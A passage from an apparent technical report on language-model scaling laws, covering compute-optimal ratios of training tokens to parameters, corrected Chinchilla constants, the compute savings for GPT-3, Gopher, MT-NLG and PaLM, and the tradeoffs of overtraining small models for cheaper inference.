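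Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. They fitted four scaling laws, first to runs at twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5, and then to a grid of ten model sizes and twelve dataset sizes. The grid fits predicted new models more accurately in 97.3 per cent of comparisons, with an average error of 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the fixed-ratio fits. On text from Wikipedia, the Chinchilla formula gave an exponent for parameters of 0.36 when fitted to the fixed ratios and 0.68 when fitted to the grid. Neither exponent is close to 0.50, and the grid fit put the lowest possible loss at zero, so covering a wide range of model and dataset sizes doesn't guarantee a sensible fit.

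The practical importance for larger models is less clear. Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison with five public collections of fully trained models, and grids did better only 47 per cent of the time. The theoretical problem is still a good reason to distrust a best ratio estimated from a narrow range of ratios. Kricheli and colleagues also checked 24 published experimental designs, and 13 failed their test for adequate coverage. DeepMind's design, which had ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed comfortably.

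### Do parameters and tokens act separately?

The Chinchilla formula adds one term for parameters to another for tokens. The benefit of a larger model is therefore the same however much text it trains on. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption at Meta and proposed a more general formula:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Here k is a fitted exponent. When k is 1, the formula is the same as Chinchilla's. When k is below 1, adding text or parameters increases the benefit of adding the other.

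They fitted it to Farseer, a public set of 404 runs with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and to 134 runs of their own. The best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. In most tests, the new formula cut the average prediction error by a factor of about 1.5 to 3 compared with the Chinchilla formula, which was least accurate for models with very many or very few tokens per parameter. But on DeepMind's original data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

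The exponent k does not change the equation for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, because raising the sum in brackets to a positive power changes the loss but not the point at which it is lowest. But fitting k changes the other constants, which do affect the best ratio. On the Farseer data, the new formula gives a best ratio that falls as compute grows, while the Chinchilla formula gives one that rises slightly. Videau and colleagues also estimated the best ratio without assuming any formula, by finding where a 1 per cent increase in parameters lowers the loss as much as a 1 per cent increase in tokens, and this estimate also fell as compute grew.

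At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter on the Farseer data, and the other estimates give 20 to 40. That budget is nearly 5,000 times the largest in the main Farseer grid, so none of these figures deserves much confidence. On Meta's own runs, the new formula gives a ratio that rises with compute. Videau and colleagues conclude that whether the ratio rises or falls depends on the dataset and the training method, including the batch sizes and learning rates that Porian and colleagues found so important.

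### Different data and larger budgets

The estimates below come from studies with different text, tokenizers and training settings.

| Study and data | Exponent for parameters | Change in best tokens per parameter with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepMind's runs | 0.51 | down 6% |
| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | 0.50 | up 1% |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 | 0.52 | down 8% |
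| DeepSeek, OpenWebText2 | 0.58 | down 30% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's data | 0.47 | up 15% |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.56 | down 22% |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's own runs | 0.46 | up 18% |

All of these exponents are much closer to 0.50 than to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, but the differences compound as compute grows. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that rose by 15 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute would reach about 35 after four such increases, while one that fell by 22 per cent each time would drop to about 7.

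DeepSeek attributed its result to the quality of the text. Its 2024 study for DeepSeek LLM compared several datasets and found that better data favoured larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter. It considered OpenWebText2 the best dataset, but Porian and colleagues used the same one and got an exponent much nearer to 0.50. They suspect that DeepSeek, with its larger compute budget, ran out of new text and repeated some of it. Data quality may well affect the best ratio, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

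Meta estimated the best ratio for Llama 3 from experiments that used 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. Extrapolated to the flagship's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵, the fitted law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. The constants printed in the paper give only about 10.5 trillion tokens, probably because of rounding. The larger budget explains only part of the difference from Chinchilla's ratio. Scaling Meta's ratio down to Gopher's budget with Meta's exponent gives around 30 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's experiments gave about 20 at that budget. Meta also used different text, a different tokenizer and a somewhat different network, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

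Better training methods could also change the ratio. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, estimated a much higher best ratio in 2024 and credited improvements since Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues doubt this, because their models included most of the same improvements and still gave a result close to Chinchilla's. The MiniCPM estimate also relied on only six ratios, from 10 to 60, and failed Kricheli and colleagues' test for coverage.

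### Mixture-of-experts models

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained mixture-of-experts models with fixed compute, varying the total number of parameters and the share that was inactive. As the inactive share rose, the best total number of parameters increased, the best number of active parameters decreased, and the loss fell.

For the same compute, a model with half as many active parameters can train on twice as many tokens, or four times as many per active parameter. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be compute-optimal at well over 20 tokens per active parameter, a ratio that would mean overtraining in a dense model.

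There may be no single best ratio to replace 20, because the best ratio depends on how many parameters are inactive. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 79 billion parameters. They found that loss kept falling as sparsity, the share of inactive parameters, rose to about 98.5 per cent, the highest in their data. They found a limit only when they accounted for hardware. Very sparse models use chips less efficiently, so a cluster completes fewer useful operations in the same time. For a small cluster running for five days, a less sparse model had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one.

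The best ratio also depends on what the model is for. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that tasks relying on memorised facts benefit from more parameters, while performance on reasoning tasks peaks near 20 tokens per parameter, counting all parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser models with the same loss. The design with the lowest loss could therefore be worse at some tasks.

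### How much the exact ratio matters

Loss changes very little near the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula and Gopher's compute budget, which give a best ratio of 18.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters (billions) | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 139 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 98 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 69 | less than 0.001 |
| 40 | 49 | 0.002 |
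| 100 | 31 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 22 | 0.014 |

Going from 10 to 40 tokens per parameter halves the model's size but changes its loss by less than 0.002. Porian and colleagues estimated that the measured loss of a well-trained small model varies by about that much because of the random starting values of its parameters and the limited text used for testing. Differences this small are hard to measure, which helps explain why careful studies disagree about whether the best ratio is 15, 20 or 40. The figures for 1 and 200 tokens per parameter are less certain because the additive formula is least accurate at the extremes, as Videau and colleagues found.

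The loss curve around the best ratio of tokens to parameters also gets flatter as compute grows. In the corrected formula, the part of the loss that more parameters and tokens could remove shrinks by about a third with every tenfold increase in compute, and the penalty for missing the best ratio by a given factor shrinks with it. Meta saw the same flattening in the experiments for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and concluded that small changes in the balance between model size and training tokens would hardly affect its flagship model's performance.

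## How much training compute does a better ratio save?

GPT-3 used about 1.6 times as much training compute as it needed to reach its predicted loss. For Gopher, MT-NLG and PaLM, the three largest models that followed it, the factor was between 1.7 and 2.9. The excess was moderate given that these models had less than a tenth of the best number of tokens per parameter. It would have been far greater if developers had kept following the 2020 scaling law as they used more compute.

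### The calculation for GPT-3

The saving is the compute a model used, divided by the least compute that would reach the same predicted loss. A saving of 2 means a better split between parameters and tokens would have reached the same predicted loss with half the compute.

The Chinchilla loss formula, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected, gives GPT-3's predicted loss. Its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens contribute:

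482.01 / (1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.3478 = 0.059 from limited parameters

2085.43 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 = 0.132 from limited tokens

Together they make 0.191, and adding the 1.817 that no model can remove gives a loss of 2.009.

The cheapest model with this loss also has 0.191 of removable loss, but in different proportions. At the best split, α times the loss from limited parameters equals β times the loss from limited tokens. Limited parameters should therefore account for β/(α + β), or 51 per cent, of the removable loss. That is 0.0981, which leaves 0.0933 for limited tokens. Solving each term for its own quantity gives:

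N = (482.01 / 0.0981)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 41 billion parameters

D = (2085.43 / 0.0933)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 780 billion tokens

Training this model would take 1.9 × 10²³ operations, 39 per cent fewer than the 3.15 × 10²³ for GPT-3. The saving is larger at inference, where the smaller model needs 82 billion operations per token and GPT-3 needs 350 billion.

OpenAI could also have kept the same compute budget and lowered the loss. The best model for GPT-3's compute has about 53 billion parameters and is trained on about 990 billion tokens, but its predicted loss is only 0.016 lower than GPT-3's.

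Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, is compute-optimal at a budget of 3.85 × 10²⁴ operations, about 12 times what OpenAI used. The factor by which a better ratio of tokens to parameters would have reduced GPT-3's training compute is much smaller than 12.

### Savings for the other large models

The table repeats the calculation for Gopher, MT-NLG and PaLM, with Chinchilla for comparison. The savings are this report's own calculations, not published estimates. The last column uses DeepMind's first set of constants, unrounded, to show how much the results depend on the fit.

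| Model | Compute used (10²³ FLOP) | Least compute for the same loss (10²³ FLOP) | Parameters of the cheapest model (billions) | Tokens of the cheapest model (billions) | Saving | Saving with the original constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 41 | 780 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Gopher | 5.0 | 2.5 | 47 | 890 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| MT-NLG | 8.6 | 2.9 | 51 | 950 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| PaLM | 25.3 | 14.6 | 116 | 2,090 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
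| Chinchilla | 5.9 | 5.9 | 73 | 1,340 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

MT-NLG has the worst result because Microsoft and Nvidia put all their additional compute into parameters. They used 70 per cent more compute than DeepMind used for Gopher, but the formula gives MT-NLG a loss only 0.005 lower than Gopher's. A 51-billion-parameter model could have matched that loss with a tenth of the inference compute per token. PaLM had slightly fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-3, and its saving is about the same.

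The original constants give savings about one and a half times as large for the four undertrained models. Those constants fit DeepMind's runs less well, so the lower figures are better estimates, but the gap is a reason not to rely much on the decimal places.

The constants also come from one collection of text, one tokenizer and one type of dense transformer, and DeepMind trained no model above 16 billion parameters for the fit. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google used other text, so the savings are strictly those DeepMind would have made by training models of these sizes on its own data. They are probably a reasonable guide to what the other developers could have saved, since later studies of different datasets also found best ratios far above 2, but nobody has trained the 41-billion-parameter model to check.

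### Why the savings are moderate

Suppose a developer trains a model k times as large as the best one for the budget, on 1/k as many tokens. Putting both changes into the loss formula gives the waste:

Waste = [(βk^(−α) + αk^β) / (α + β)]^(1/α + 1/β)

The budget does not appear in this expression. The waste depends only on how far the model's size is from the best size. When k is close to 1, it simplifies to:

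ln(waste) ≈ ½(α + β)(ln k)²

Because the error is squared, a small error in model size wastes little compute, but a large one wastes a lot. A model twice the best size uses 1.19 times as much training compute as necessary. The factor rises to 1.9 at four times the best size, 4.2 at eight times, and 11 at sixteen times.

GPT-3 was 3.3 times the best size for its training compute, PaLM 3.5 times, Gopher 4.2 times and MT-NLG 6 times. At these sizes, the wasted compute is noticeable but not yet severe.

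Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a model 2.2 times the best size needs about 20 per cent more compute, and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 25 per cent. The two laws therefore agree closely on how much extra compute a small error in size requires, though they disagree about which size is best.

### Following the 2020 rule to larger budgets

The exponent for model size is 0.73 under the rule of Kaplan and colleagues and 0.51 with the corrected constants, so each tenfold increase in compute makes a model built by the older rule another 1.65 times too large. Extending both rules to 10²⁵ operations shows how quickly this adds up:

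| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters, 2020 rule (billions) | Tokens, 2020 rule (billions) | Parameters, corrected formula (billions) | Tokens, corrected formula (billions) | Waste under the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.27 | 6.2 | 0.26 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 42 | 40 | 9 | 184 | 2.2 |
| 10²³ | 224 | 74 | 29 | 566 | 3.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 139 | 96 | 1,740 | 7.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 6,460 | 258 | 312 | 5,340 | 17 |

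At about 10¹⁹ operations, the older and newer rules call for the same model, so a developer working at that scale would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the older rule. At 10²⁵ operations, the older rule calls for 6.5 trillion parameters and 0.04 training tokens per parameter. That model's predicted loss is 1.974, the same as Chinchilla's, but training it takes 17 times as much compute.

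No developer built anything like it. At GPT-3's budget, the rule gives 517 billion parameters and a waste of 5.5. With the largest plausible correction for batch size, it gives 310 billion and 2.9. OpenAI chose 175 billion parameters, which avoided much of that waste. The 10²⁵ row also uses more than ten times the budget at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their predictions to break down.

The bottom rows may understate the wasted compute. At 10²³ operations and above, the 2020 rule gives fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, the range that Besiroglu and colleagues left out of their fit. Some of DeepMind's runs with very little text had losses up to 70 per cent higher than those of models with similar compute.

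### The share of algorithmic progress

"Algorithmic progress" means improvements that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated from about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In a rougher extrapolation from the pooled results of their ten best statistical models, they estimated that progress from 2014 to 2023 had the same effect as using about 22,000 times as much compute, though no comparison in their data shows a gain that large.

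They separately estimated that replacing the 2020 scaling law with Chinchilla's improves efficiency by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for models on the scale of PaLM. Because efficiency gains multiply, their shares have to be measured on a logarithmic scale, where the new scaling law accounts for between 6 and 14 per cent of the 22,000-fold gain.

The estimate for PaLM is more than twice the saving of 1.7 calculated above. Ho and colleagues compared the loss each law predicts when a developer follows it exactly, because they considered the ratios of GPT-3 and PaLM close to optimal under the 2020 law. But that law's formula for model size gives about 0.2 tokens per parameter at GPT-3's budget and 0.08 at PaLM's, while the actual ratios were 1.7 and 1.4. The same loss also may not mean the same quality under both laws, since OpenAI and DeepMind fitted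 them to different text with different tokenizers.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoided the second problem by judging both rules with Chinchilla's formula. They wanted to find out which innovations the 22,000 consisted of. Their experiments and estimates from other studies account for a factor of 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

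- 352 came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers scaled by the 2020 rule.
- 3.7 came from changing to Chinchilla's split of parameters and tokens.
- About 2.6 came from everything else they included, such as better optimizers and mixture-of-experts designs.

The change in the split accounts for 16 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, but Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's original, rounded constants. The corrected constants give a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.7, or about 11 per cent. The total stays at 3,360 because the factor for transformers rises to compensate. The choice of constants matters more at larger budgets. At 10²⁵ operations, their formula gives a waste factor of about 46 with the original constants and 17 with the corrected ones.

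The total of 3,360 is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. Changing the measured difference between the scaling exponents of LSTMs and transformers by a quarter can change the total to between 485 and 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also say they don't know which rule most developers followed. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, estimates of software progress in general can change by close to a factor of ten when researchers relax some of their assumptions.

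Despite these doubts, the estimated savings from correcting the ratio are roughly similar. At the pace that Ho and colleagues measured, a 1.6-fold saving in compute equals six months of algorithmic progress, and a 2.9-fold saving equals thirteen. These savings are large for a change that required no new architecture, but small compared with a decade of algorithmic progress.

### Better text and better model recipes

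Experiments from 2026 suggest that improvements in training text mattered more. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include choices such as the optimizer, learning rate and layer design. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

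With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, training on the newest text cut the compute needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and using the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. (Gundlach and colleagues also arrived at 3.7 for the change in the split, but this is a coincidence.) Using both together improved efficiency by 57 per cent a year, or a factor of about 15 over six years, well below the factor of about 44 from multiplying the two separate gains.

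Neither figure includes the correction to tokens per parameter. Patel and Han searched for the best model size separately for each recipe and dataset, so even the 2019 recipe had a good ratio. The correction would have had little effect anyway, because the two scaling rules agree at 10¹⁹ operations.

Correcting the ratio is therefore an additional gain, though at GPT-3's scale it is smaller than the factor of 12 for text. The comparison is less clear for large models. The gain from the correction grows with compute if developers would otherwise have followed the 2020 rule, while Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text.

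### What changes for forecasts

Erdil calls the move to Chinchilla's law a "one-time effect", because a developer can correct the ratio only once. A forecast that extrapolates from past efficiency trends should therefore leave it out, though this makes little difference to the long-run rate. Ho and colleagues' total efficiency gain, a factor of 22,000 over those nine years, implies a halving time of about 7.5 months. Removing their highest estimate of the Chinchilla gain, a factor of 4, lengthens the halving time to about 8.7 months, which is well inside their confidence interval.

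The choice of baseline can distort a forecast more. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a gain that depends on scale can look like continuing progress when compute is growing. The advantage of the corrected formula over the 2020 rule rises from a factor of 7.8 at 10²⁴ operations to a factor of 17 at 10²⁵. If compute grows 4.1 times a year, the rate they use for notable models, that rise looks like an efficiency gain of about 60 per cent a year, even though there is no gain relative to a developer who already trains at the best ratio.

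Parameter counts have lost most of their value as a measure of compute or capability. When developers trained nearly every model on about 300 billion tokens, compute was proportional to size, so the parameter count was enough to estimate it. Once token counts varied, it no longer was. Meta's Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B are the same size, but Llama 3-70B took about 7.5 times as much compute to train.

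Extrapolating model size also failed. The largest models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Erdil calculates that at that pace, they should have had close to 10 trillion by the end of 2024. Instead, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was outperforming the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks. Besides the better ratio, Erdil attributes this to training small models to imitate large ones, training on text generated by other models, and growing demand for inference. Total parameter counts have since risen again, but mainly in mixture-of-experts models, which use a few per cent of their parameters at a time.

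Training compute is still informative, but two models with the same training compute can now differ widely in quality and in the compute needed to run them. MT-NLG and Llama 2-70B each took about 8.5 × 10²³ operations to train. By the corrected formula, with the best split between parameters and tokens, reaching Llama 2-70B's loss would take 2.8 times as much compute as reaching MT-NLG's. Llama 2-70B also uses less than a seventh as many operations per token at inference. A forecaster who knows a model's parameter and token counts can calculate the least compute that would reach the same loss and compare models on that basis, but neither count is public for the leading closed models.

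### Equal loss and equal ability

Developers could publish the loss itself. Pachocki proposed this as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), and released the company's own figures. Pachocki argued that developers should use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, to compare their progress and to inform shared safety standards.

Loss already reflects the split between parameters and tokens, so a large model does not score well on size alone if it is undertrained. But loss covers only pre-training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems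 and write code.

The later stages of training now matter a lot. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models had the same perplexity. Their scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. It is uncertain whether the same holds for closed models.

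This problem affects the savings calculated for GPT-3 and its successors less, because developers at the time did much less training after pre-training. But the calculations still only estimate the compute saved in reaching a predicted loss. A 41-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's loss might do better than GPT-3 at some tasks and worse at others, as Chinchilla's uneven gains over Gopher suggest.

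## When does cheaper inference justify training past the compute-optimal ratio?

Training a small model past the compute-optimal ratio lowers total compute if the model later processes enough tokens for its users. Llama 2-7B, trained at 286 tokens per parameter, used about 1.9 times the minimum training compute needed for its predicted loss, and its smaller size offsets the extra compute after about 1.5 trillion tokens of inference. Its lower inference cost may offset the extra training cost after less than a tenth as many tokens, because chips are inefficient at generating text. Developers who let a model attempt each question many times have a reason to use even higher ratios.

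Heavy overtraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune and more likely to degrade when its parameters are stored at low precision, although later studies attribute much of this to the learning rate.

### Adding inference to the budget

Sardana and colleagues minimise 6ND + 2NS for a fixed loss, where S is the number of tokens served. Suppose a developer makes the model 1 per cent smaller. Training and inference compute both fall by 1 per cent. To win back the lost quality, the developer has to train on more tokens, which adds to training compute only. The savings and the costs balance when:

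αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × βB/D^β

Without the bracketed factor, the equation is the condition for a compute-optimal model. S/3D is inference compute divided by training compute. When the two are equal, the bracket is 2, and the ratio of loss from limited parameters to loss from limited tokens should be twice that of a compute-optimal model. The equation has no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically, using DeepMind's original constants.

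*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* gives the main example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training that model on 577 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10²² operations, and serving it takes 5.2 × 10²². A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 1.24 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss, which raises training to 5.2 × 10²² operations but reduces serving to 2.8 × 10²². The total falls by 17 per cent, from 9.7 × 10²² to 8.0 × 10²² operations.

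With heavier use, at 10 trillion served tokens, a 13.6-billion-parameter model replaces a 30-billion-parameter one. The smaller model needs 2.84 times as much training text and saves 28 per cent. The last column below shows both replacements recalculated with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants.

| Compute-optimal model | Replacement | Tokens served | Published saving | Saving with corrected constants |
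|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 17% | 28% |
| 30 billion | 13.6 billion | 10 trillion | 28% | 41% |

The corrected savings are larger because the original constants overestimate the compute-optimal ratio. With the original constants, the two compute-optimal models have 44 and 52 tokens per parameter, while with the corrected constants both have about 20. At the higher ratios, training takes up more of the total compute, so there is less inference compute to save.

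Training past the compute-optimal ratio gains little if the model will get little use. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model when expecting to serve 100 billion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 6-billion-parameter model on 18 per cent more text. They assume that equally good models get the same amount of use whatever their size, but note that a smaller model responds faster and may get more.

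### The break-even point for Llama 2-7B

The figures below for Llama 2-7B are this report's own calculations using the corrected constants. With 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the model has a predicted loss of 2.065, of which 0.182 comes from limited parameters and 0.066 from limited tokens. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss would have 19.6 billion parameters and be trained on 384 billion tokens.

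| | Llama 2-7B | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.4 × 10²² | 4.5 × 10²² |
| Operations per served token | 14 billion | 39.2 billion |

Llama 2-7B therefore used 1.86 times the minimum training compute but is 2.8 times smaller. Each served token saves 25.2 billion operations, and the additional training took 3.88 × 10²², so the break-even point is:

3.88 × 10²² / 2.52 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.54 trillion tokens

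At 3 billion tokens a day, reaching the break-even inference volume would take about 17 months. DeepMind's original constants give a similar volume, 1.1 trillion tokens, because by those constants Llama 2-7B used only 1.3 times the minimum training compute.

At the break-even point, Llama 2-7B and the compute-optimal model use the same total compute. A model between them in size, with 10.8 billion parameters and 820 billion training tokens, would use 18 per cent less. The table shows which model would reach Llama 2-7B's predicted loss with the least total compute for different amounts of use.

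| Tokens served | Best parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Total compute saved against the compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.6 | 384 | 20 | none |
| 1 trillion | 12.0 | 700 | 58 | 12% |
| 10 trillion | 7.0 | 2,030 | 290 | 49% |
| 100 trillion | 4.7 | 8,250 | 1,750 | 70% |

Meta's choice of 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens is almost exactly right if the model serves 10 trillion tokens at inference. Meta released the model for anyone to download, so the relevant figure is the total served across all users, most of whom pay for their own inference, and nobody has measured that total.

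These results depend on the loss formula holding for Meta's text and at 286 tokens per parameter, which is near the top of the range in DeepMind's experiments. The last row of the table is well outside that range.

### Counting dollars instead of operations

To estimate real costs, Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50 per cent of their peak speed when training a model or processing a request, but 1 per cent when generating a reply. They assume 70 tokens per request and 215 per reply, the averages in a large set of real conversations. They also assume that training chips rent for $1.50 an hour and inference chips for $1.10, and that each parameter is stored in 8 bits during inference.

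On these assumptions, much higher ratios are best. For a model that matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter compute-optimal model and serves 5 trillion tokens, total operations are lowest with 16.4 billion parameters and 3.27 trillion training tokens, about 200 tokens per parameter. Total cost is lowest with 8.58 billion parameters and 12.1 trillion training tokens, or 1,400 per parameter, which cuts the bill from $10.8 million to $4.5 million.

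At the same prices, Llama 2-7B's additional training would cost roughly $100,000, which savings on inference would recover after about 400 million requests, or a little over 100 billion tokens. This estimate assumes 1 per cent utilisation, which is at the low end of what chips achieve. A busy service can use its chips better by processing many requests together, which would put its break-even point between 100 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

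### Experiments at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

All these calculations assume that a small model keeps improving long past the compute-optimal ratio. Harm de Vries, a machine-learning researcher, questioned this in 2023. According to Sardana and colleagues, he proposed a critical size, about 30 per cent of the compute-optimal size, below which a model could never match the compute-optimal model's loss however long it trained.

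"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" reports results from 47 models trained on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss and benchmark error rates kept falling throughout that range. From 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, loss fell at nearly the same rate with each increase in compute. But only the 150-million-parameter model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. The 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run at 20.

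A loss that keeps falling could still be approaching a floor, so it doesn't rule out a critical model size. The Chinchilla formula contains such a floor, because the loss from limited parameters remains even after unlimited training. With the corrected constants, no model smaller than 15 per cent of the compute-optimal size can match the compute-optimal model's loss. For Llama 2-7B's loss, the minimum is about 2.9 billion parameters. The experiments are evidence against a hard limit that stops small models from learning, but the formula that Sardana and colleagues rely on still implies a minimum size for reaching a given loss, about half the one de Vries proposed.

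They also found that the formula exaggerates the value of more text when fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios. They fitted it first to their runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, then to sets that included progressively higher ratios, and the curve became flatter each time. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the fit to the lowest ratios predicts that going from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.22, while the fit to all 47 runs predicts about 0.11.

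Neither number is very reliable, because the estimate of the lowest possible loss rose from 0.17 to 1.45 between those two fits, and no version of the formula matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model. But if the bias also affects DeepMind's constants, a small model needs more text than calculated above, and the break-even points come later.

### Many attempts at each question

Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each request once. A developer can also have a model answer the same question several times and keep a correct answer if there is one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

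1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of 27 attempts will succeed about 75 per cent of the time. A small model can make more attempts than a large one for the same inference compute, so repeated sampling gives developers another reason to train a smaller model.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into a scaling law. They fix the training compute at 6ND and the inference compute per token at 2Nk, so halving the model's size doubles the number of attempts. One version of their law adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

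L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

When inference compute is fixed, the number of samples per question (k) falls as the parameter count (N) rises, so the new term penalises large models. The other version predicts the success rate directly and accounts for differences in question difficulty. In both versions, the optimal ratio is far more than 20 training tokens per parameter.

The researchers fitted the laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Most of the models came from an earlier study by Porian and colleagues, and the researchers trained the rest at higher ratios of tokens to parameters. The eight tests were four public benchmarks and four sets of 1,000 short questions written by other AI models.

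The table compares models that used the same training compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the same inference compute per token. Each score is the percentage of questions with at least one correct attempt.

| Test | Best overtrained model | Score | Model chosen without counting inference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37 million | 49.9 | 455 million | 27.3 |
| Simple reasoning | 37 million | 57.9 | 901 million | 18.4 |
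| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 14.6 | 901 million | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 37 million | 1.4 | 901 million | 0.3 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 149 million | 0.14 | 611 million | 0.07 |

The 37-million-parameter model won on six of the eight tests. At this budget, it was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could make 27 attempts at each question, while the 901-million-parameter model could make only one.

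The study's "Chinchilla optimal" comparison model is a weaker benchmark for the 20-token rule than its label suggests. On seven of the tests, it had 611 million or 901 million parameters, or only 5 to 11 tokens per parameter. The LAMBADA comparison is the fairest because its 455-million-parameter model had about 20 tokens per parameter at this budget, and the much smaller model still clearly outperformed it.

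Counting a question as solved when any attempt is right also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer. A program can often do this for code or a formal proof, but a person asking a factual question usually can't. The study's models are tiny, some of the scores are close to zero, and its forecasts extend to 10²⁵ operations, about 400,000 times its largest training budget. The researchers also fitted both versions of their laws without the new, heavily overtrained models, then predicted those models' results. Both sets of predictions were somewhat too optimistic, with errors of 2.8 and 8.4 per cent.

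Their calculation also differs from that of Sardana and colleagues in that it keeps the training and inference budgets separate and ignores how many questions users ask. It therefore cannot show when additional training saves more compute at inference than it uses, but it does show that the best use of a fixed training budget depends on how people will use the model.

### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

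Lower pre-training loss is useful only if the advantage survives later training, and Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case in which it didn't. They fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Each copy had been saved at a different point in pre-training. After fine-tuning, the copy saved at 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one saved at 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. The 3-trillion-token copy had been the best before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was roughly level with the copy saved at 1.5 trillion.

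The drop appeared at about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no such drop in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 2-7B, at 286 tokens per parameter, was therefore probably not overtrained enough to show one. Many later small models have much higher ratios.

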